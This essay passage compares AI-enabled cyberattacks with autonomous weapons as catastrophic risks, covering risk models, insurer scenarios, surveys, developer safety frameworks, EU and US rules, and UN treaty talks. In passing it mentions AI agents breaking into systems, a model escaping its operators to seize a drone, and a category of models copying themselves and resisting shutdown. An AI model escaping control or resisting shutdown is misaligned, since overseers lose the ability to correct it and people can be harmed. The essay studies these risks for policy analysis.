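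Mistakes also have a large effect on the results of a panel of nine. One human expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

The exercise is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If they mainly disagree about how many new gangs AI will attract, researchers can count gangs over the next few years and see who was right. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and that doesn't happen, someone can find the faulty number. This is much harder with a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

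### Why such models miss rare disasters

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for invoice fraud. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. According to Murray and colleagues, it fell because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled hackers and gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average. The narrower ranges are a side effect of the method, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes espionage less damaging.

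The same problem would be much worse in a model of catastrophes, because a few huge events may do most of the harm, as they do in wars and data breaches. Murray and colleagues accept that damage per attack probably follows this pattern and that people struggle to account for extreme cases when estimating an average. They suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that governments may care more about the chance that losses exceed a certain amount than about the expected loss.

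The models also work poorly for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the equipment that processes uranium. There are no such hackers today, and multiplying zero by any amount of help from AI still gives zero. An expert would have to make up a number instead of adjusting a known one, and the same is true of every cyberattack that might kill a million people.

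The researchers left out improvements in defence, which makes their estimates too high if companies use AI to protect themselves. They also left out wholly new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

Some of the figures are already out of date. For the large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI couldn't meaningfully help with the sophisticated parts of the attack, but that a model able to complete the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. AI agents have since broken through AISI's hardest range and taken control of equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory, so they are probably closer to a model that can complete those tasks.

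### Bayesian networks and phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a model that people would keep correcting as evidence arrives. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file.

Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and each arrow for an influence. One point might be the quality of messages AI can write, and another the number of people who fall for them. Each point has a probability for each of its possible states, and these probabilities depend on the states of the points that lead to it. Learning the true state of one point changes the probabilities of the others.

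A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that criminals have an AI tool that writes expert-level messages. If they have it, there is a 60 percent chance of a surge in successful phishing this month, and if they don't, the chance is 15 percent. Then a surge occurs:

chance that they have the tool = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50 percent

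The surge has raised the probability from 20 to 50 percent. An analyst could then work out how much more likely a large fraud has become.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler. They treat each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, so they can't represent partial success, and they make each step depend only on the one before. Jackson and colleagues want to include more kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results, incident reports and expert judgement, with each expert's estimate weighted by how confident that expert is.

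A claimed advantage of Bayesian networks is that they don't need a history of catastrophes. Engineers have used them to study how a small accident at one industrial plant can spread to the next, even though major accidents are rare. But engineers know a good deal about how fires and explosions spread. For a cyberattack that cuts off power to a continent, experts would have to supply most of the important numbers, and the network would only combine them consistently.

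Jackson and colleagues contrast their approach with repeated random sampling, which they say typically needs established historical data. The contrast is weaker for SaferAI's models, which sample randomly from ranges that experts estimated. Both approaches depend on expert judgement where there are no historical data.

One suggested way to help separate good models from bad ones is to give a model only what people knew before a certain date and check whether it would have predicted what happened next, such as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. This test works for espionage and phishing, which happen often enough to produce results within a few years, but it can't work directly for a global catastrophe.

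### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers have thought harder about extreme losses, because one very bad year could bankrupt them. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the London insurance market Lloyd's and Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies imagined hackers damaging 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaving 93 million people without power. They estimated the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. They focused on economic losses, though they also expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed.

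About 62,000 of those 93 million people would die in an ordinary month. A month-long blackout would have to raise the death rate to 17 times normal to kill a million more, and all of those deaths would be in one country.

Lloyd's judged that a cyberattack destroying 50 generators fell within the one-in-200-years standard that insurers must be able to survive. A yearly chance of one in 200 is about 5 percent over ten years. But regulators chose that standard to test whether insurers hold enough money, and nobody has observed how often such attacks happen.

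In 2023 the same two organisations studied a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three scenarios that ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The loss in the worst scenario exceeds the $10 trillion at which Bostrom and Ćirković would call a disaster a global catastrophe, although the attack might kill few people directly.

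Both scenarios show how large a loss could be if the attack succeeded, but not how much AI has changed the chance of success. Both appeared before AI agents could carry out a long attack.

Insurers have little commercial reason to estimate losses that their policies exclude. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Most ordinary policies also exclude war, which would leave insurers with little reason to estimate the losses from a drone swarm. Their lack of a scenario for autonomous weapons therefore reflects who would pay for the damage more than how likely it is.

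### What a model of autonomous weapons would need

SaferAI designed its method for four kinds of risk that Murray and colleagues took from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons aren't on the list, partly because the EU's AI law doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

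The same arithmetic would easily apply to swarms. A researcher could multiply the number of states and armed groups that have a swarm by the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the deaths a successful attack causes, but these numbers are hard to find.

| What a model needs | Evidence for ransomware | Evidence for an autonomous drone attack on civilians |
|---|---|---|
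| Number of attackers | Police records and counts of criminal groups | Counts of drones made, most of which need a pilot |
| Attempts per year | Partial records, mostly of successful attacks | No confirmed attack by a large swarm |
| Chance of success | Surveys of victims and data from security companies | Ukrainian success rates against targets that a person had already found |
| Harm per attack | Surveys of costs and ransoms | Aguirre's assumptions about how many drones would kill |
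| Measure of what AI can do | Public benchmarks | Separate military trials that measured different things |

The second row would cause the most trouble. Suppose ten governments each had a swarm and a one-in-1,000 chance of using it against a city in any year, that half of such attacks succeeded, and that each success killed 100,000 people:

expected deaths per year = 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 500

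If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the answer would be 5. All these numbers are invented, and the chance that a government orders a massacre is the only one that drone tests cannot reveal. A historian could estimate how often governments have killed civilians on that scale, but they did so with weapons that needed many willing soldiers. If Aguirre is right that autonomous weapons would remove this limit, the historical rate would be a poor guide to the future risk.

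Researchers could obtain some of the other numbers. A government could use drones without explosives to test how well a group of them finds mannequins in an empty town and how many of the drones get past nets and jamming. It could publish the result as a range without revealing how the weapons work. Investigators could record how much autonomy the drones in recent attacks had, which would give analysts better data than total casualties. Even then, the model would cover only direct killing. To include escalation, researchers would need a second model of how a clash between machines might lead to nuclear war, and that model would have the same problems as Aguirre's estimate.

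Cyberattacks therefore have much better public models than autonomous weapons, but this advantage largely disappears for global catastrophes. SaferAI's best-tested model covers a crime that happens many times a year. Someone applying the same method to an attack that kills a million people would have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths, much as they would for a swarm of autonomous weapons.

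### Official assessments

Intelligence agencies can use secret information that public models lack. The NCSC forecast in its November 2026 annual report that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Eastern Eye reports that the agency also thinks Russia and China are highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by then. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects an unprecedented increase in incidents within months, because AI can find weaknesses that organisations have ignored for years.

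British intelligence analysts use a standard scale for expressing probability, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. If the NCSC followed that scale, this judgement is one of the few official ones about AI and infrastructure that can be converted into a number.

The 85 percent estimate is for a fairly modest event. Critical infrastructure includes health care, food and finance as well as energy, and criminals have already used ordinary ransomware against British hospitals. The prediction would come true if a gang used AI-written malware to lock one hospital's files for a day. The estimate is therefore compatible with almost any view about whether AI could help to kill a million people.

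These judgements are hard to check. In May 2025, for example, the NCSC wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. One could argue that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face proved this forecast wrong, or that it doesn't count because no attacker was using the agents. Even if it counts, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent on the British scale, so the attack shouldn't have been a great surprise. A single outcome can't show whether the NCSC's probabilities are accurate, though a long series of precise forecasts could.

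The NCSC deals with computer security, so it doesn't compare cyberattacks with autonomous weapons. That it warns about cyberattacks but not drone swarms is therefore no evidence that cyberattacks are the greater risk.

### Surveys that ask about both threats

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 American adults in June 2018 about 13 problems that AI might cause, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Respondents said how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

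The four problems that respondents rated highest were AI-enabled cyberattacks, surveillance, false content online and threats to data privacy. Autonomous weapons ranked lower. The description of cyberattacks mentioned stolen information as well as power grids and hospitals, so a high score could reflect worry about identity theft or about a national blackout.

The comparison is also partly indirect, because most respondents did not rate both threats. To keep the survey short, Zhang and Dafoe showed each person only five of the 13 problems, chosen at random. About 770 people would have rated any one problem, and only about 260 would have rated both cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. These samples are large enough to compare the average ratings of the two threats.

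The question about "large numbers of people" favours cyberattacks, because a theft of personal data can affect 100 million people without killing any of them, far more than are affected by a weapon that kills 10,000. Respondents probably also had more experience of cyberattacks. WannaCry and the theft of about 147 million Americans' records from the credit agency Equifax had both made headlines the year before the survey, while few respondents had heard of an attack by an autonomous weapon. Their answers are good evidence of what Americans wanted governments to deal with in 2018, but weak evidence of which threat could kill more people.

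Later surveys have been larger or more expert, but several of the best known don't separate AI-enabled cyberattacks from autonomous weapons. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers how worried they were about 11 scenarios over the next thirty years. False information worried them most. One scenario was about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, with engineered viruses as the example, but none was specifically about either cyberattacks or autonomous weapons.

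The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* ranks 33 risks by severity, based on a survey of more than 900 experts. "Cyber espionage and warfare" came fifth for the next two years and ninth for the next ten. Autonomous weapons were not listed separately. An expert who feared them might have given a higher score to war between states, which came third for the next two years, or to the harmful effects of AI. The cyber category includes attacks that do not use AI.

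The way researchers classify AI risks can also prevent future surveys from rating the two threats separately. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used catalogue published in 2024, puts cyberattacks and the development or use of weapons into a single category. Experts asked to rate its categories would give one score for both threats.

Forecasters have estimated the probability of larger disasters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Karger and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, a threshold about 800 times the one million deaths that Maas and colleagues require.

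| Survey | Who answered | Result for cyberattacks | Result for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 American adults | Among the top 4 of 13 problems | Outside the top 4 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | No separate question | No separate question |
| World Economic Forum | More than 900 experts | 5th of 33 over two years, 9th over ten | No separate question |
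| Karger and colleagues | Specialists and superforecasters | No separate estimate of a catastrophe | No separate estimate of a catastrophe |

The median specialist in the tournament gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 8 and 4 percent. Forecasters could reasonably have counted deaths from a nuclear war under nuclear weapons even if drone swarms, or hackers breaking into a warning system, had provoked the war. The tournament's estimates therefore can't be divided between cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

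Question wording can also change how people judge a single threat. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told the weapons would protect American troops. A fair survey would describe both threats at the same scale. It might ask each respondent how likely an AI-enabled cyberattack is to directly kill a million people by 2050, how likely autonomous weapons are to do so, and how likely each is to set off a nuclear war.

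Experts could answer those questions, but it would be very hard to tell who was right. Even a century without such a disaster would be only weak evidence that the yearly chance was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

Forecasters can be tested sooner on smaller events, such as a cyberattack that leaves a million people without power for a week or an autonomous weapon that kills 100 civilians in one attack. Accurate forecasts of these events would be some reason to trust the same people about larger disasters, but a limited one, because an attack that kills a million people would require failures of defence, recovery and political restraint that the smaller events might not involve.

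## How developers, governments and treaty bodies rank the two

Few surveys ask people to compare AI-enabled cyberattacks with autonomous weapons, but the rules that companies and governments adopt show some of their priorities. AI developers' safety rules cover hacking in detail but barely address autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), while they deal with cyberattacks in other forums.

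### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and handles dangerous abilities in its models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI can release such a model only with strong safeguards.

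A model reaches Critical if, with or without tools, it can produce zero-day exploits of every degree of severity for many well-protected critical systems, and no person has to help it. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if someone can give it nothing more than a broad goal and it then works out a new way to attack a well-defended target and carries out the whole attack. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

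OpenAI first applied this threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which corresponds to the part of the definition about zero-day exploits.

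Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful use (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026). In November it gave a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating but offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The rating describes what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is once safeguards are in place. OpenAI went from its first warning to a broad release in 27 days, so it evidently thought it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level quickly. A critic could take that speed as a sign that the rule on halting development is weak, since OpenAI itself judges when its safeguards are good enough. But the company did accept about 20 percent in added computing overhead for its new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety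 rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Why the framework leaves out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's framework covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far lower than a million deaths. It also favours counting deaths over money. If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, then:

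damage treated as equal to one victim = $200 billion ÷ 2,000 = $100 million

Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds imply a value of only $1 million per death. By OpenAI's standard, NotPetya's $10 billion in damage would be a twentieth of what counts as severe harm, while a drone attack that killed 2,000 people would meet the threshold. Even at $10,000 per death, 25 times Aguirre's estimate, that attack would cost $20 million to carry out. So the size of the harm can't be why OpenAI's framework omits autonomous weapons.

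Its other criteria explain this better. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify how advanced AI models could lead to the harm and can measure the ability with tests. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Hacking fits these criteria well, partly because researchers can measure it cheaply. An autonomous weapon, however, may not need one of OpenAI's models. Russia's V2U, for example, uses a small commercial computer, and a program that recognises people in camera images doesn't have to be a large language model.

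This explanation is inferred from the criteria, and it accounts for only part of the omission. OpenAI also lists research categories, which are abilities it wants to study but does not yet track. One is helping someone build a nuclear weapon, although OpenAI has no control over nuclear weapons. A coding model could help engineers write software for coordinating a swarm, and OpenAI could test for that too.

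The research list also includes an ability close to the one that worries Dubber and Lazar. OpenAI calls it "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", meaning that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. In 2025 the company considered its understanding of this threat too immature for a formal threshold, so its rules are stricter about advanced hacking ability than about the ability to replicate and resist shutdown.

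In its descriptions of Critical risks, OpenAI mentions "millions of deaths" only for biology. For cybersecurity, it warns of a "catastrophe" in which someone hacks military or industrial systems, but gives no death toll. The inclusion of cybersecurity in the framework therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI expects a cyberattack to kill a million people.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for AI that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that could automate AI research. It set none for hacking, which it listed as an ability to keep investigating. Yet hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. The lack of a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a developer thinks a danger is small.

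The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Unlike OpenAI's approach, this depends on how many attackers would use the model and how often they would succeed, as well as on what the model can do. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold.

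None of these frameworks sets a threshold for autonomous weapons. The companies deal with weapons mainly through usage rules for customers. OpenAI's usage policy, for example, forbids using its models to develop weapons. Such rules are easier to change than the model itself, and a company can agree on different terms with a particular government. Google went further in February 2025 and dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

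### What European and Californian law covers

The EU's code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. SaferAI took its four kinds of risk from this code. Developers must assess all four, which include cyber offence but not autonomous weapons, though they should also look for other risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and a Californian law, shows how a developer applies the list. It sorts hacking ability into three tiers, and the highest repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. But its threshold for harm is much lower, covering any risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The drone strikes on Kalogi in Sudan killed more than 100 people, but nothing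 suggests that a model from OpenAI or any similar company contributed to them.

The same document's loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. This would cover a model that escaped its operators, took over an armed drone and killed people. It would not clearly cover an army that deliberately put a model in charge of a drone, because the army would have chosen to give up control.

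The AI Act exempts purely military systems because, according to its preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Parliament had called for an international ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, so the exemption doesn't mean that European lawmakers thought the weapons harmless. California's law similarly excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including the armed forces, from its definition of catastrophic risk.

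The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that more than 30 countries support, is limited to general-purpose AI. Its 2026 edition has a section on cyberattacks but none on autonomous weapons. The cyberattack section concludes that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Many autonomous weapons rely on specialised software, so their absence mostly reflects the subject that governments gave the experts.

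### The Pentagon's rules and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 governs the United States' own autonomous weapons but excludes cyber capabilities. It allows such weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

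Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. Among other things, they check that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't stay within the limits its commanders set. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks. The exemption doesn't mean these weapons are safe, since the Patriot battery that shot down an American jet in 2003 was also defensive.

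These rules became part of a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted new terms that would allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that they might one day be vital for national defence. Pentagon officials replied that they did not plan to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

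On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against firms linked to foreign rivals. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

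OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The terms it published bar the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the directive doesn't require human approval of each attack, this clause may add little to the Pentagon's existing rules. The Pentagon can also change its policy, although OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force when they signed.

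Anthropic therefore took a serious commercial risk over a threat for which its safety framework had no threshold. That is better evidence of a priority than a policy document, because it cost the company something. But it isn't evidence that Anthropic ranked autonomous weapons above cyberattacks. The dispute was also about surveillance, and Amodei publicly justified the refusal mainly by arguing that unreliable weapons could hit the wrong people. In a January essay, he had raised the larger danger that a huge army of armed drones could help a government defeat its rivals or crush opposition at home.

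### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

Other governments have tried to limit autonomous weapons through the CCW. Before its Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, Chronicle.lu, 2026).

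A hundred countries would be more than three-quarters of the CCW's 128 parties, but any single party can block a decision. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. The delegates then spent the last two days weakening the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the changes:

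| Stage of the talks | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as a possible replacement for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify how existing law applies |
| Friday night | Negotiating an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
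| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiating an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| By 3:30 a.m. | A decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of his account comes from closed meetings. But other reports support its main points. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

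Neither Russia nor the United States would commit to binding rules, but their positions differed. Løvold reports that Russia's chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which appeared before the talks ended, says that Washington proposed spreading any negotiations over five years. If that is right, the United States wanted a slow process, while Russia wanted no process that could be called a negotiation.

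The experts now have until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, according to A News. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have agreed to draft something but any of them can still stop it from becoming law.

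Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Governments used separate processes to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might also lack the countries best able to build huge swarms.

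The CCW talks show that most governments consider autonomous weapons a serious problem, but they don't show that governments expect a global catastrophe. The convention deals with weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its members would have reason enough to act if a weapon killed a few hundred civilians by mistake.

### Cyberattacks at the United Nations

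Governments have agreed to more limits on cyberattacks than on autonomous weapons, though the main limits on states are voluntary. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The General Assembly endorsed the group's recommendations. That December, Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine.

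The General Assembly also adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. It would bind the countries that ratify it, but it covers criminals and police cooperation, and doesn't restrict the cyber agents that an army might build. The UN has no talks devoted to such agents comparable to the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. Judged by diplomatic attention alone, autonomous weapons would seem more dangerous than military AI cyber agents, but the developers' frameworks seem to imply the opposite.

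### Danger or jurisdiction

Institutions may treat the two differently because they consider cyberattacks the greater danger, but the evidence is mixed. Developers, who know their models better than anyone else, have given hacking a formal place in their safety rules, and OpenAI has paid for extra monitoring because of it. If danger explained the pattern, though, organisations with authority over both threats should also rank cyberattacks higher, and the evidence that they do is weak. The American government tests commercial models for hacking ability through a civilian institute and reviews autonomous weapons through the Pentagon, so neither office has to choose between them.

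The other reading is that each body acts on what it controls. A developer can test its own model, refuse a request for malicious code and cut off a customer, but it can't inspect a drone factory. The EU gave its limited authority over military matters as a reason for leaving them out of the AI Act. The CCW was set up to restrict weapons, so its members discuss drones rather than chatbots. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most useful test of this reading, because a contract gave the company some control over how the military used its model, and the company then acted on autonomous weapons despite having no threshold for them.

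This second reading fits the evidence better, but control is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's interest in nuclear weapons shows that a developer can study a danger it doesn't control. Developers also have a self-interested reason to worry about hacking. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to get past the company's safeguards could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Developers have less reason to restrict lawful weapons that a government customer wants.

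Self-interest also explains why governments with control over a risk don't always act to reduce it. Russia and the United States have more power over the future of autonomous weapons than most of the countries that want a treaty, and they resisted binding limits in Geneva. Their resistance shows that they value the weapons or want to keep their options open. It is weak evidence of how many people they think the weapons could kill, since governments have also kept nuclear weapons knowing how destructive they are.

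## Arguments for putting one threat first

Companies and treaty bodies mostly act on the dangers they control. Donors, researchers and students choosing a career are freer to choose which threat should get their next dollar or year of work. Some people put AI-enabled cyberattacks first, and some put autonomous weapons first. Others think engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI matter more than either, or treat both threats as parts of the larger problem of war between great powers.

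### The case for cyberattacks

Support for putting cyberattacks first comes more from what AI companies do than from explicit arguments. Dubber and Lazar come closest to arguing for it. They think a self-copying agent would be harder to stop than a rogue weapon, but they don't say where a donor's money should go.

One reason to start with cyberattacks is that AI's hacking ability is growing quickly. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, AI could handle tasks about 200 times as long by the time a law that took three years to pass was in place. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they can monitor their customers and cut them off. Persuading those companies is also easier than persuading every army. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, whereas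 a city can't protect itself from drones simply by buying the same drones.

Better computer security would also reduce other dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that an AI-enabled cyberattack might give attackers access to nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons or the information needed to make a bioweapon. Turchin lists hackers taking over a robotic army as one way a drone catastrophe could begin. Kyle Bogosian, who has written against campaigns to ban autonomous weapons, is less worried about such takeovers, because armies usually protect their equipment better than civilians do.

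But control over access may not last long. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months, so a company that withholds a dangerous model mainly gives defenders a few months to prepare. The delay helps defenders who use it, but many small utilities won't.

Cybersecurity is much less neglected than work on autonomous weapons. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. An extra million dollars would add 0.0004 percent to that, or 0.04 percent if only a hundredth of the total protects against catastrophic attacks. But a waterworks wouldn't pay in full for the deaths its failure might cause, so it has too little reason to train staff to run the plant by hand. A donor's money spent on that training could do far more good than the average dollar spent on security.

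### The case for weapons that already kill

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the danger from autonomous weapons depends on fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligent AI, and is therefore nearer. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, complains that people who discuss AI safety ignore military AI, although it may carry the highest stakes.

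Both compare military AI with AI safety in general, so neither shows that weapons should come before cyberattacks. AI agents have already broken into companies, so the cyber threat doesn't depend on distant technology either. Explaining how weapons would kill many people takes fewer assumptions, because a cyberattack kills on a large scale only through a long loss of essential services. But somebody has to order a drone massacre, while an escaped cyber agent could cause deaths that nobody wanted.

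Matt Lerner, who leads research at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks the weapons are arriving quickly. In the organisation's *What happens when war gets automated?*, he writes that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, not far above Aguirre's estimate of $400. Lerner's figure looks low. At $500 a drone and 15 to 18 drones per casualty, the rough ratio calculated earlier from Ukrainian figures, each casualty would cost $7,500 to $9,000, and the cost per death would be higher because some casualties survived. Human pilots also flew most of the drones.

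Lerner also cites a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters there gave a 75 percent chance that autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. This is useful evidence that they expect the weapons to spread beyond armies. But 50 deaths is one twenty-thousandth of a million, so the forecast is little help in judging the risk of a global catastrophe.

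### Aguirre's precedent argument

In his Future of Life Institute essay, Aguirre argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). That would be a different reason to start with these weapons, one that would hold even if they never killed a million people.

Aguirre expects that controlling AGI will require rival powers to cooperate, and he doubts that they could create the necessary methods and institutions quickly. Bodies that already work on AI rules, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier. As a result, they get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate a race to build AGI. Making rules for autonomous weapons would provide that practice, and Aguirre thinks this is where success would be easiest.

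The two problems have a lot in common. In both, countries may cut corners on safety because they fear coming second. Secrecy makes it hard to know what a rival has built. Systems are dangerous early on because they make mistakes and later because they work well. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also require governments to agree on which decisions people may hand over to machines.

Aguirre had some evidence that an agreement to ban autonomous weapons would be popular. In one survey, 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them, and in a European poll, 73 percent favoured a treaty banning them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both, and Aguirre acknowledged that the public understood the issue poorly and could easily change its mind. He also thought few companies yet made money from the weapons a treaty might ban.

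The sceptic who debated Aguirre under the essay asked whether the 1997 treaty against landmines had taught anyone much about AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a better comparison, since it limited a dangerous technology while leaving the civilian industry healthy. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. It shows that countries can agree to a ban, but also that they can secretly break one that nobody can check. Countries can also leave a ban, as five of Russia's neighbours did when they left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026.

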